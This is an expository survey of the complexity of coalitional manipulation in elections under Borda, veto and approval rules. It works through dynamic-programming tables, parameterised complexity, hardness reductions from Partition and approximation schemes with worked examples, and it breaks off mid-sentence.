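# Dynamic programming for voting manipulation: parameters, tables and limits

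## Coalition manipulation, score capacities and the measures of running time

In computational social choice, coalitional manipulation is the problem of deciding whether a group of voters who know all other votes can vote so that a candidate of their choice wins. For some voting rules, a short calculation is enough. For others the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other famous problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case as elections grow, so exact algorithms can still be fast when some part of the input is small. Many of these algorithms use dynamic programming, which builds up the coalition's votes in small steps and stores partial results in a table. The size of the table largely determines the running time.

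### Elections and scoring rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes, each of which ranks all the candidates from best to worst. A scoring rule gives each candidate points for its position in each vote and elects the candidate with the highest total. The coalition supports a candidate p, and the other m candidates are called rivals, so there are m + 1 candidates in total. Many papers use m for the total number of candidates, so their m is one larger than the m used here.

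The Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives m points to the candidate in first place, m − 1 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues report in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) that Slovenia uses it in parliamentary elections and that Kiribati and Nauru use modified forms. The veto rule gives one point to every candidate except the one in last place. Under k-approval, the first k candidates in a vote get one point each and the rest get none. Plurality is 1-approval.

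Suppose that four voters have cast the votes a>b>c>p, a>b>p>c, c>a>b>p and p>b>c>a. The totals depend a good deal on the rule:

| Rule | a | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Veto | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2-approval | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Plurality | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Candidate a wins under Borda, b wins under veto, and the two tie under 2-approval. Candidate p does not win under any of the four rules.

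Votes may also carry weights. A voter of weight w counts as w voters who all cast the same vote, so in an unweighted election every voter has weight 1. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang point out in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that weights arise when a delegate represents a community or when a parliamentary group votes as one.

### The manipulation problem

The input to coalitional manipulation is the set of candidates, the votes of everyone outside the coalition, the candidate p, and the number t of manipulators, with their weights if there are any. The question is whether the t manipulators can vote so that p wins.

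Researchers deliberately assume that the manipulators have full information: they know every other vote exactly. This favors the manipulators, but full knowledge is a special case of any model of partial knowledge, as Conitzer and colleagues observe, so a problem that is hard with full knowledge remains hard with less. The assumption also separates the difficulty of finding the right response from the difficulty of guessing other people's votes. For a scoring rule, the coalition needs to know only the candidates' current totals.

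Papers differ in how they treat ties. Yang and Guo (2013), in *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems*, break ties at random, so the coalition can be sure of its result only if p is the unique winner, with strictly more points than every rival. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, mainly study the co-winner version, in which p succeeds as long as nobody has more points. Davies and colleagues break ties in the coalition's favour, which is equivalent. The formulas below require a unique win, and switching to the co-winner version changes one number in them by one.

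Manipulation is widely studied because no reasonable voting rule excludes it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s shows that, when at least three candidates can win, every deterministic rule without a dictator has elections in which some voter gains by misreporting her preferences. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that a rule might be manipulable in principle and still safe in practice if working out the right vote takes too long. They supported this with a tie-breaking scheme similar to those used at chess tournaments, under which anyone can compute the winner quickly but a single manipulator faces an NP-complete problem (one that is NP-hard and whose "yes" answers are quick to check).

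Davies and colleagues proved that coalition manipulation under Borda is NP-hard, but they found optimal coalition votes for nearly all the random elections they generated. It is therefore unclear how much protection the hardness gives in practice.

### Why p can stand first in every manipulator's vote

If a coalition can make p win under a scoring rule, it can do so with every manipulator ranking p first. Yang and Guo call this clearly true and give no proof, but the proof is short. Suppose p wins and one manipulator has ranked another candidate, d, first. Swapping p and d in that vote cannot lower p's total or raise d's, because a higher position never earns fewer points. No other total changes, so p still wins. Repeating the swap for each such manipulator puts p first in every coalition vote. The argument works for every scoring rule, with or without weights, and for either treatment of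 ties.

The argument for ranking the favourite first relies on additive scores. In the chess scheme that Bartholdi and colleagues studied, a candidate's secondary score depends on how well the opponents it defeated have done, so ranking the favourite first can help its rivals.

### Capacities

Once p stands first in every coalition vote, its final Borda total is no longer in doubt. It is score(p) + t·m, where score(·) denotes the points from the votes outside the coalition. A rival c ends with score(c) plus whatever the manipulators give it. For p to be the unique winner, c must finish at least one point behind, so the manipulators can give c at most

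g(c) = score(p) + t·m − score(c) − 1

points. This number is the capacity of c. In the co-winner version the −1 disappears. With weights, the sum of the manipulators' weights replaces t. For another scoring rule, the points for first place replace m.

If some capacity is negative, the coalition cannot succeed, because it cannot take points away from a rival. Otherwise the existing votes matter only through the m capacities. Each manipulator gives the m rivals m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0 points in some order, and the problem is to decide whether the t manipulators can choose their orders so that no rival receives more than its capacity. This is the same as filling a grid, with a row for each manipulator and a column for each rival, so that every row contains each number from 0 to m − 1 once and no column's sum exceeds that rival's capacity. No rival can get more than t·(m − 1) points this way, so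 any larger capacity can be lowered to that figure without changing the answer.

In the four-vote election a single manipulator cannot succeed. She can lift p from 4 points to 7, but a already has 8, and the capacity of a is 4 + 3 − 8 − 1 = −2. A tie is out of reach too. Two manipulators lift p to 10 points, and the capacities become 1 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. They add up to 7. The two manipulators have 2·(2 + 1 + 0) = 6 points to place, so there is one point to spare, and the votes p>c>a>b and p>c>b>a fit:

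| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the coalition votes | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Capacity with t = 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Points from p>c>a>b | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Points from p>c>b>a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Final score | 9 | 8 | 9 |

So p wins with 10 points. Ignoring who casts which vote, there are 21 pairs of votes with p on top, and three of them make p win. Besides the pair above, these are p>c>b>a cast twice, and p>b>c>a together with p>c>a>b.

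Comparing totals, as above, is a quick test that can rule out a manipulation, and Betzler and colleagues strengthen it. Any j rivals together receive at least 0 + 1 + … + (j − 1) = j(j − 1)/2 points from each vote, so the j smallest capacities must add up to at least t·j(j − 1)/2, for every j. In the example, the sums are 1, 3 and 7 and the requirements are 0, 2 and 6. Passing the test does not guarantee success. If one manipulator faces four rivals with capacities 1, 2, 2 and 2, every inequality holds, but the vote must give some rival 3 points and no rival has that much capacity.

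For unweighted veto and k-approval, counting is enough to decide whether the coalition can succeed. Under veto, each manipulator gives p a point and withholds a point from exactly one rival. A rival c falls behind p once at least score(c) − score(p) + 1 manipulators have vetoed it, and the coalition succeeds exactly when these numbers, ignoring negative ones, add up to at most t. In the four-vote election they are 2 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so the coalition needs seven members under veto, compared with two under Borda.

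Under k-approval, the coalition has t·(k − 1) approvals left after approving p, and rival c can receive at most min(t, g(c)) of them. If no capacity is negative and these limits add up to at least t·(k − 1), the manipulators can place all the remaining approvals by going through the rivals one at a time and taking turns approving them, so that nobody approves the same rival twice. This method does not work for Borda because its positions are worth different amounts.

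### One manipulator: the greedy algorithm

A single manipulator can still find a winning Borda vote quickly, using a procedure by Bartholdi and colleagues. She puts p first, then works down the ballot, placing at each position any remaining rival whose capacity covers that position's points. If no remaining rival fits a position, she concludes that p cannot win.

An exchange argument shows that she can choose any rival who fits, because an early choice never uses up a rival she needs further down. Suppose a successful vote agrees with hers down to a certain position, worth s points, where she has placed c and the successful vote has d. The successful vote then has c somewhere lower. If c and d are swapped in it, c gets s points, which is within its capacity because she checked, and d gets fewer points than before. The vote is still successful, and it agrees with hers one position further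 down. Repeating this step turns the successful vote into hers. She also cannot get stuck while a successful vote exists, because once the two votes agree on everything above a position, the rival whom the successful vote puts there is still available to her and fits.

The manipulator needs at most about m² checks, because there are m positions and at most m rivals to try at each. Bartholdi and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of rules, including two based on pairwise contests between candidates.

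The four-vote election is an example once the first of the two manipulators has voted p>c>a>b. The scores are then 9 for a and 7 each for b, c and p, so the second manipulator faces capacities of 0 for a and 2 each for b and c. Either b or c can take the 2 points, so p wins with either p>b>c>a or p>c>b>a.

The first manipulator has no similar protection. Suppose she votes p>b>a>c. This gives b 2 points and a 1 point, which exactly fills their capacities for t = 2. Any vote by the second manipulator then gives at least one of them another point or more, exceeding its capacity. Of the four votes that respect the capacities on their own, this is the only one that makes it impossible for the coalition to succeed, and checking one position at a time cannot detect it.

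In 2011, Davies and colleagues and Betzler and colleagues independently proved that unweighted Borda manipulation is NP-complete with two manipulators. Both groups reduced from the problem of finding two permutations whose entries add up to prescribed sums, and Betzler and colleagues needed only three votes outside the coalition. Betzler and colleagues also derived hardness for each fixed coalition size of three or more, but from an unproved conjecture, and *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) lists the case of more than two manipulators as still open. When the coalition size t is part of the input, the problem is NP-hard because it includes the case t = 2.

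### Dynamic programming

Weighted manipulation with two rivals is a case where a table can replace a search. Suppose six voters voted a>b>p and five voted b>a>p, so that a has 17 points, b has 16 and p has none. The coalition has four members with weights 2, 3, 3 and 4, a total of 12. If they all rank p first, p gets 2·12 = 24 points, and the capacities are 6 for a and 7 for b. Each manipulator then only has to choose which rival to put second. That rival gets points equal to the manipulator's weight, and the other gets none.

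With 2 choices for each of t manipulators, there are 2^t combinations to try, and most of this work is repetition. After the first few manipulators have voted, only the total number of points they gave a matters to the remaining steps, because b has received the rest of the weight cast so far. The pair (i, x), meaning "the first i manipulators have voted and a has x points from them", is a state, which records everything about a partial solution that later steps need.

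The table has one entry R(i, x) for each state, which is true if the first i manipulators can bring a to exactly x points. Initially R(0, 0) is true and R(0, x) is false for every other x. Let w be the weight of manipulator i. She puts either b or a second, so

R(i, x) is true exactly when R(i − 1, x) or R(i − 1, x − w) is true.

This recurrence computes the entries for the first i manipulators from those for the first i − 1, so the table is filled in order of increasing i. Values of x above 6, the capacity of a, can be discarded.

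| Weights of the manipulators so far | Possible totals for a, up to 6 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

At the end b has 12 − x points and may have at most 7, so x must be 5 or 6. Both totals are in the last row, so p can win. The votes can be recovered by recording beside each true entry which of the two choices made it true, then tracing back from the last row. For instance, the total is 5 when the manipulators with weights 2 and 3 put a second and the other two put b second.

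The running time of such an algorithm is the number of table entries times the number of choices examined for each. Here that is 5 · 7 = 35 entries with two choices each, which is no improvement on checking all 16 combinations. But with forty manipulators whose weights are at most 100, there are about a trillion combinations and fewer than 170,000 entries. The main task in designing a dynamic program is choosing a state that records enough to make the recurrence correct without making the table too large.

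### Measuring the running time

The two-rival table is fast only because the weights are small. If each weight has sixty binary digits, there are around 2^60 possible totals and the table is too large to be practical, although the input still fits on a page. Such an algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers in the input but not in the number of digits needed to write them.

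Other measures describe how the running time depends on one feature of the input, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·N^c, where k is the parameter, N the input size, c a constant and f any computable function. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with Vertex Cover, which asks for k vertices of a graph that touch every edge. The algorithm picks an edge that no chosen vertex touches yet. At least one of its endpoints must be in the solution, so the algorithm tries each in turn and repeats the step until it has chosen k vertices or covered every edge. This gives at most 2^k branches, each of which takes polynomial time.

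An FPT algorithm may still be too slow to use, because the definition only requires f to be computable. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability and Parameterized Complexity, Applied to Problems From Computational Social Choice* (Lindner and Rothe, 2008) gives an example from Kemeny's voting rule, which looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the votes. The parameter is the largest number of candidate pairs that any two voters rank in opposite order. The factor f is nearly 50 billion when the parameter is 4 and over 240 trillion when it is 5.

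XP is a weaker guarantee than FPT. A problem is in XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed value of the parameter, but the exponent may grow with the parameter. For a parameter k = 10 and an input of size N = 1,000, an FPT running time of 2^k·N is about a million steps, while an XP running time of N^k is 10^30. Unweighted manipulation, with the number of rivals m as the parameter, has a simple XP algorithm based on an enumeration by Conitzer and colleagues. There are m! votes with p on top, and only the number of manipulators who cast each one matters. With t manipulators, that number lies between 0 and t, so there are at most (t + 1)^(m!) possibilities. For three rivals this is (t + 1)^6, a polynomial in t, but for five rivals the exponent is 120. For unweighted Borda this enumeration is far from the best possible, since the problem is also FPT in the number of candidates,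 by integer programming.

If a problem is NP-hard for some fixed value of the parameter, it is para-NP-hard, and even an XP algorithm would imply P = NP. Weighted Borda manipulation is para-NP-hard for the number of rivals, because it is NP-hard with only two. Take positive integers y₁, …, y_t with an even sum S. Let one voter of weight S vote a>b>p and another of weight S − 1 vote b>a>p, and let the manipulators have weights 2y₁, …, 2y_t. The capacities are S for a and S + 1 for b, and the manipulators must give these rivals 2S points in total, in even amounts. Each rival must therefore get exactly S, so p can win only if the integers split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they do is the NP-complete problem Partition.

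Unweighted Borda manipulation is NP-hard even with two manipulators. It is therefore para-NP-hard for the number of manipulators t, and unless P = NP no algorithm runs in polynomial time for every fixed t. A dynamic program can still use a table whose size is exponential in the number of candidates m. In the weighted problem, a small m is not enough, and the table must also exploit small weights or few manipulators.

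O* notation omits factors that are polynomial in the input size, which makes the exponential factor easier to see. For Kemeny's rule, Lindner and Rothe describe a table with an entry for each subset of the candidates. With r candidates and n votes, filling the table takes time proportional to 2^r·r²·n, or O*(2^r).

The W-hard problems lie between FPT and para-NP-hardness. The standard example is Clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices all joined to one another. Trying all sets of k vertices takes about n^k steps on n vertices, so Clique is in XP, but nobody has found an FPT algorithm. Problems at least as hard as Clique in this sense are W[1]-hard. Dominating Set asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. Problems at least as hard as Dominating Set are W[2]-hard, and researchers regard this as even stronger evidence against an FPT algorithm.

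Transferring such hardness requires a parameterised reduction, a translation that runs in FPT time and whose new parameter depends only on the old one. Swapping the edges and non-edges of a graph turns a clique of size k into an independent set of size k (k vertices with no edge between them). The parameter stays the same, so Independent Set is W[1]-hard. The vertices outside an independent set of size k form a vertex cover of size n − k, but this translation is not a parameterised reduction because the new parameter also depends on n. That is why Vertex Cover can be FPT while Independent Set, as far as anyone knows, is not.

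W-hardness rests on the assumption that FPT and W[1] differ. According to Molter, this assumption plays the same role in parameterised complexity as P ≠ NP does in classical complexity. For two decades researchers have also been able to derive it from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for logical formulas with three variables per clause, requires exponential time. They have used ETH to prove much finer lower bounds than "not FPT".

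In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, so ETH is false. ETH therefore no longer supports FPT ≠ W[1], but FPT ≠ W[1] has not been refuted. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. The post also notes that the algorithm yields nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers that add up to a given target, where the best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. Splitting the manipulators' weights between two rivals is a problem of this kind.

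## Tables that record the points each rival has received

The table for two rivals and manipulators of weights 2, 3, 3 and 4 recorded only the points that a had received so far. With more rivals, the table must record the points of each one. The state is then a pair (i, x), where i is the number of manipulators who have voted and x = (x₁, …, x_m) lists the points each rival has received from them.

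### The recurrence and the size of the table

Let R(i, x) be true if the first i manipulators can vote so that the rivals receive exactly the points in x. R(0, x) is true only for the vector of zeros. If manipulator i has weight w, her vote puts p first and gives the rivals w times the points m − 1, m − 2, …, 0 in some order. Write v for the vector of points before weighting. Then

R(i, x) is true exactly when R(i − 1, x − w·v) is true for at least one order v.

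Later votes never take points away, so a vector in which some rival exceeds its capacity cannot lead to a solution, and the algorithm leaves it out. Each rival c then has g(c) + 1 possible values, from 0 to g(c), which gives ∏(g(c) + 1) vectors for each prefix of manipulators. The algorithm tries up to m! orders at each vector, so filling the table takes about t · m! · ∏(g(c) + 1) steps. The coalition succeeds exactly when some entry for i = t is true.

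The table can leave out one rival's points, because they follow from the points of the others. A manipulator of weight w gives the rivals w·m(m − 1)/2 points in total, whatever order she chooses, so the sum of x depends only on i. The algorithm must still check that the missing number lies between 0 and that rival's capacity. The best rival to leave out is the one with the largest capacity. The fixed sum also means that the algorithm cannot shrink the table by discarding vectors that give every rival at least as many points as another vector does. If two different vectors have the same sum, each gives some rival more points than the other does.

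In the four-vote election, two manipulators of weight 1 faced capacities of 1 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. The true entries are these:

| Manipulators so far | Points of (a, b, c) |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) |
| one | (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1) |
| two | (1, 1, 4), (0, 2, 4), (1, 2, 3) |

The full grid has 2 · 3 · 5 = 30 vectors per row, and leaving out c reduces it to 6. The vector (1, 2, 0) comes from the vote p>b>a>c, and the coalition cannot succeed if it casts this vote first. The table keeps the vectors for all four possible first votes, so including this one does not affect the result.

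The savings come from sequences of votes that lead to the same vector. Twenty manipulators of weight 1 facing five rivals can vote in 120^20 ways, roughly 4·10^41. None of them can give a rival more than 80 points, so with one rival left out there are at most 81^4 vectors per prefix, about 43 million. In general, the unweighted table takes at most t · m! · (t(m − 1) + 1)^(m−1) steps, up to a small factor. For a fixed number of rivals this is a polynomial in t of degree m, whereas the enumeration by Conitzer and colleagues has degree m!. (Whether the exponent m can be avoided as well is a matter for hardness results, at least when the votes carry weights.)

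The algorithm can also reduce the factor m! by filling each manipulator's ballot from the bottom up, one rival at a time, and recording which rivals it has already placed. This set determines the next position, so the algorithm needs to record nothing else about the ballot. Each vector then requires at most m·2^(m−1) choices instead of m!. With ten rivals, that is 5,120 instead of 3,628,800, but with four or fewer there is no gain.

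The recurrence also works for other scoring rules, with their points for second place, third place and so on replacing Borda's m − 1, m − 2, …, 0. Rules with few distinct point values need fewer choices per table entry. Under veto, for example, a manipulator has only m different votes, one for each rival she might put last.

### Two rivals: a subset-sum table

With two rivals, the table has a single coordinate, and filling it amounts to solving Subset Sum. Suppose six voters vote a>b>p and eight vote b>a>p, so that a has 20 points, b has 22 and p has none. Three manipulators have weights 3, 5 and 6, and a tie counts as a success. They raise p to 28 points, so a can receive at most 8 more points and b at most 6. The manipulators must give a and b 14 points in total, so a must receive exactly 8.

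Now suppose seven voters vote each way. Each rival starts with 21 points and has a capacity of 7, and a has to receive exactly 7. The total capacity is still 14.

| Weights so far | Totals for a, capacities 8 and 6 | Totals for a, capacities 7 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| 3, 5 | 0, 3, 5, 8 | 0, 3, 5 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 0, 3, 5, 6 |

In the first election, the table contains the total 8, and the coalition wins by having the manipulators of weight 3 and 5 rank a second while the third ranks b second. In the second election, the table does not contain 7, because no selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7, so p cannot win. Adding up capacities does not distinguish the two cases.

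The same reduction to a single number works for every scoring rule with three candidates. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) points out that weighted manipulation then becomes two-way number partitioning, which means dividing numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. The paper adds that elections with more than three candidates seem to need other methods, except under veto and plurality. The score-vector table is one such method.

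The algorithm is only pseudo-polynomial, because its table grows with the size of the weights. If every weight in the first election is multiplied by a million, including those of the voters outside the coalition, the manipulators weigh 3, 5 and 6 million and the capacities are 8 and 6 million. The answer stays the same, and each number in the input is only about twenty binary digits longer. But even if the table records the points of b, which has the smaller capacity, a row grows from 7 entries to 6,000,001.

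Dividing the weights by their common factor would undo the increase in table size in this example, but changing one weight by a single unit would remove the common factor. Storing only the true entries is more reliable, because there are at most 2^i of them after i manipulators, so three manipulators never need more than eight. With forty manipulators and 60-bit weights, both this bound and the one based on the size of the weights are too large to help.

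### The reduction from Partition

A better way of filling the table is unlikely to remove this weakness, because weighted Borda manipulation is NP-hard even with two rivals. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), with a reduction from Partition that leaves both rivals with the same capacity. For integers k₁, …, k_t with sum 2K, their election has 6K − 1 voters with the ranking a>b>p, 6K − 1 with b>a>p, and one manipulator of weight 6kᵢ for each kᵢ.

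| | a | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the coalition votes | 18K − 3 | 18K − 3 | 0 |
| Capacity | 6K + 2 | 6K + 2 | |
| Points from the coalition if the integers split evenly | 6K | 6K | 24K |
| Final score | 24K − 3 | 24K − 3 | 24K |

If the integers split into two groups that each sum to K, p wins when the manipulators of one group rank a second and those of the other rank b second. The capacities leave four points to spare, but the coalition cannot use them because it gives out points in multiples of 6. Each rival must therefore receive exactly 6K points, so p can win only if the integers split evenly.

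For the integers 3, 5 and 6, K is 7. There are 41 voters each way, the weights are 18, 30 and 36, and each capacity is 44. The weights total 84, so a must take at least 84 − 44 = 40 points. No selection of the weights adds up to between 40 and 44, so p cannot win. Adding the integer 8 adds a weight of 48 and raises K to 11 and each capacity to 68. Now p can win, because 18 + 48 = 30 + 36 = 66.

Conitzer and colleagues later generalised the construction to every scoring rule for three candidates except plurality. Let first place be worth α₀ points, second place α₁ and last place 0, with α₁ at least 2. Doubling all the values can always ensure this without changing the winner. The construction uses (2α₀ − α₁)K − 1 voters each way and manipulators of weight (α₀ + α₁)kᵢ. For Borda, doubled to 4, 2 and 0, this gives 6K − 1 and 6kᵢ again. The construction does not work for plurality, where α₁ is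 0, because manipulators who rank p first have no points left to divide.

The hardness proof is consistent with the table because a row has 6K + 3 entries, and K can be exponentially larger than the space needed to write it down. Forty integers close to 2^60 occupy about 2,400 binary digits, while a row would have more than 10^20 entries. Because K can be this large, the construction represents the outside votes as one voter of weight 6K − 1 for each ranking, since listing them singly would take exponentially long. The reduction yields hard elections only when the weights are exponentially large. If no weight exceeds some fixed polynomial in t, a row has polynomially many entries for any fixed number of rivals, and the table solves the problem in polynomial time.

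### The largest capacity as a parameter

Borda manipulation remains NP-hard if only the number of rivals or only the number of manipulators is limited. It is NP-hard with just two rivals when votes are weighted, and with just two manipulators even when they are unweighted. The largest capacity, G, limits both numbers.

Take an unweighted Borda election that the coalition can win. Its t manipulators give the rivals t·m(m − 1)/2 points in total. No rival receives more than G, so the total is at most m·G. Dividing by m/2 gives

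t(m − 1) ≤ 2G.

The count of points behind this inequality appears in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) as a necessary condition on the capacities taken together. Replacing each capacity with the largest one gives t ≤ 2G and m ≤ 2G + 1 when there are at least two rivals. The algorithm first checks the inequality and answers "no" if it fails. Otherwise the table has at most (G + 1)^(m−1) ≤ (G + 1)^(2G/t) vectors per prefix, and the m! orders per vector are also bounded by a function of G. Borda manipulation is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for G, with a running time of 2^O(G log G) up to polynomial factors. The same argument works for weighted votes with the sum of the weights in place of t, so a small G also rules out large weights.

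For G = 10, the inequality allows these combinations at the limit:

| Manipulators t | Largest number of rivals m | Vectors per prefix, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 25,937,424,601 |
| 4 | 6 | 161,051 |
| 5 | 5 | 14,641 |
| 10 | 3 | 121 |
| 20 | 2 | 11 |

The table works best with many manipulators and few rivals. It is a poor choice in the first row, where the coalition could instead try all 11! (about 40 million) possible first votes and use the greedy algorithm to choose the second manipulator's vote for each.

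Assuming that G is small is also a strong restriction. Once the algorithm has lowered every larger capacity to t(m − 1), where t is the number of manipulators and m the number of rivals, G lies between t(m − 1)/2 and t(m − 1) in every election that passes the check. Both ends of the range occur. For example, G equals the lower bound when two manipulators face rivals who all have capacity m − 1, and any vote and its reverse then give each rival exactly m − 1 points.

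The problem is NP-hard even with two manipulators, when the numbers are small and no useful capacity exceeds 2(m − 1). *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) shows this with what it calls tight elections, in which the capacities add up to the number of points that the coalition must place. Every rival must then receive exactly its capacity, as in the two-rival examples with weights 3, 5 and 6. The table is large in the paper's tight elections because the vectors have many coordinates, whereas in the Partition elections it is large because a single coordinate has an enormous range.

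A kernelisation is a polynomial-time procedure that shrinks an instance, without changing the answer, to a size that depends only on the parameter. *Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting* (2014) proves that unweighted Borda manipulation has a kernel of size polynomial in the number of candidates, provided that the number of manipulators is also polynomial in the number of candidates. Shrinking the capacities is the easier step, but the kernel must itself be an election. The proof therefore constructs outside votes that reproduce the required score differences, using an extra candidate whose score is too low to matter.

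### Rounding the weights: an approximation scheme

Large weights make the table large. Rounding the weights to smaller numbers shrinks the table but loses some precision. *Approximability of Manipulating Elections* (Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2008) uses rounding in an algorithm with an approximation guarantee. Because p either wins or does not, the paper needs a measure of how close a manipulation comes to succeeding. It uses p's margin, which is p's score minus that of its strongest rival and is negative when p is losing. The coalition tries to maximise β, the amount by which its votes raise this margin.

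A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) takes an instance and an error ε between 0 and 1, and returns votes whose β is at least (1 − ε) times the best possible, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. Brelsford and colleagues give one for every fixed scoring rule in which first place is worth strictly more than second. "Fixed" includes the number of candidates, so Borda with three candidates and Borda with four have separate algorithms. The exact problem is NP-complete for nearly all these rules, because Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra had proved that weighted manipulation is NP-complete for each fixed scoring rule unless all positions below the first are worth the same.

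Let the rule give α₀ points for first place and α₁ for second, and let w_max be the heaviest manipulator's weight. The algorithm works in units of

u = ε·w_max/(t·α₁)

and rounds every manipulator's weight up to a multiple of u. In these units no weight exceeds tα₁/ε rounded up, so no rival can collect more than about t²α₁²/ε units. For a fixed number of rivals the table is then polynomial in t and 1/ε, however many digits the original weights had. The algorithm fills it with the rounded weights, without cutting it off at the capacities. From the last row it picks the vector that keeps the strongest rival's final score, outside points included, as low as possible. The manipulators cast the corresponding votes with their true weights.

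Rounding up adds less than u to each weight, so it adds less than t·α₁·u = ε·w_max to any rival's total. The strongest rival's final score is at least α₁·w_max in any solution, because the heaviest manipulator must rank some rival second. The votes found therefore keep that score within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible.

Suppose three manipulators with weights 3,141,592, 4,669,201 and 6,000,000 face two rivals under Borda, and the rivals have equal scores from the other voters. For ε = 0.1 the unit is 200,000, and the weights round up to 16, 24 and 30 units. A row of the table then needs at most 71 entries, compared with almost 14 million for the exact weights. The most even split gives one rival 16 + 24 = 40 units and the other 30. The first rival actually receives 7,810,793 points, about 190,000 less than the table's estimate of 8,000,000. This split happens to be optimal for the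 exact weights too.

A close approximation of the strongest rival's final score does not guarantee a close approximation of β. If the rivals already have billions of points from voters outside the coalition, a one per cent error in a final score can exceed everything the coalition contributes. Brelsford and colleagues solve this problem in two steps. Let W be the sum of the manipulators' weights. A rival who trails the strongest one by more than α₁W cannot catch up whatever the coalition does, so the manipulators can place all such rivals directly behind p and ignore them. The algorithm then subtracts the lowest remaining outside score from all the scores, which leaves the differences unchanged. After this, each remaining rival has at most α₁W points from outside and gets at most α₁W from the coalition, so the strongest rival's final score is at most 2α₁W.

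The optimum is at least W. If every coalition vote ranks p first, p gains α₀W points and each rival gains at most α₁W, and α₀ and α₁ differ by at least 1 because they are whole numbers. Running the first algorithm with the smaller error ε/(2α₁) gives an absolute error of at most εW, which is at most ε times the optimum.

This last step is why first place must be worth more than second. Under veto with two tied rivals and a single manipulator, p and one rival each receive the manipulator's full weight. The margin does not change, so the optimum is 0 and any absolute error is too large.

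The scheme does not decide whether p can win, as the Partition elections show. If the integers split evenly, the coalition can raise p's margin by 18K points, and p wins by 3. If the closest split is off by one, the coalition can raise the margin by only 18K − 6, and p loses by 3. Distinguishing these outcomes requires an ε smaller than about 1/(3K), which makes the running time polynomial in K rather than in the number of its digits.

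A small extra vote can replace that precision. Brelsford and colleagues state that, whenever the given manipulators could succeed, an algorithm can find successful votes for them and one additional manipulator, whose weight is ε·w_max rounded up. They omit the proof, which is short. The optimum is at most α₀W, which is at most α₀·t·w_max, so an approximation with error ε/(α₀t) misses it by at most ε·w_max points. The additional manipulator ranks p first, which increases p's lead over every rival by at least her own weight, enough to cover that error.

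The scheme stops working when the number of candidates is part of the input, most clearly for veto. Brelsford and colleagues reduce from 3-Partition, which asks whether 3m integers between B/4 and B/2 with sum mB can be split into m triples that each sum to B. One voter of weight B ranks the m rivals above p, and the integers are the manipulators' weights. If no manipulator vetoes p, p ends with mB points. Each rival starts with B points and gains mB minus the weight of the manipulators who veto it, so it finishes no higher than p only if that weight is at least B. The manipulators' total weight is mB, so each rival must receive vetoes of weight exactly B. Since every integer lies between B/4 and B/2, this takes exactly three manipulators per rival.

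Unlike Partition, 3-Partition remains NP-complete when the numbers are written in unary, where a number n takes n symbols. The difficulty therefore does not come from large weights, and rounding them would not remove it. An FPTAS would solve the problem exactly. Under veto, β is a whole number no larger than the total weight mB, so with ε = 1/(mB + 1) the error would be less than 1 and the approximate answer would be the optimum. In unary, 1/ε is polynomial in the input size, so the algorithm would run in polynomial time and P would equal NP.

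The same argument rules out an FPTAS for k-approval with k of at least 2, and more generally for rules that give points only to the first k positions. Some of those rules make first place worth more than second, so that condition does not guarantee an FPTAS once the number of candidates is unbounded. For many candidates, *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules*, by Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, accepts an additional error that grows with the manipulators' total weight.

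## Tables that record which positions are filled

Large weights enlarge the table of points because the algorithm adds one vote at a time, so its state must include each rival's total until the last manipulator has voted. Yang and Guo avoid this by placing one rival at a time. They choose the rival's positions in all t coalition votes together, which settles its total. The algorithm compares the total with the rival's capacity and then discards it. To place the remaining rivals, it needs only a record of which positions are still free.

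The table of points corresponds to filling a grid row by row, where each row is a manipulator and each column is a rival. Yang and Guo fill the same grid column by column.

### The state and the recurrence

Every manipulator ranks p first, so m positions remain in each vote, worth m − 1, m − 2, …, 0 points before weighting. It is simplest to name each position by its points. Take a set C of rivals and, for each manipulator i, a set Z_i of positions in her vote, where every Z_i has as many elements as C. The entry

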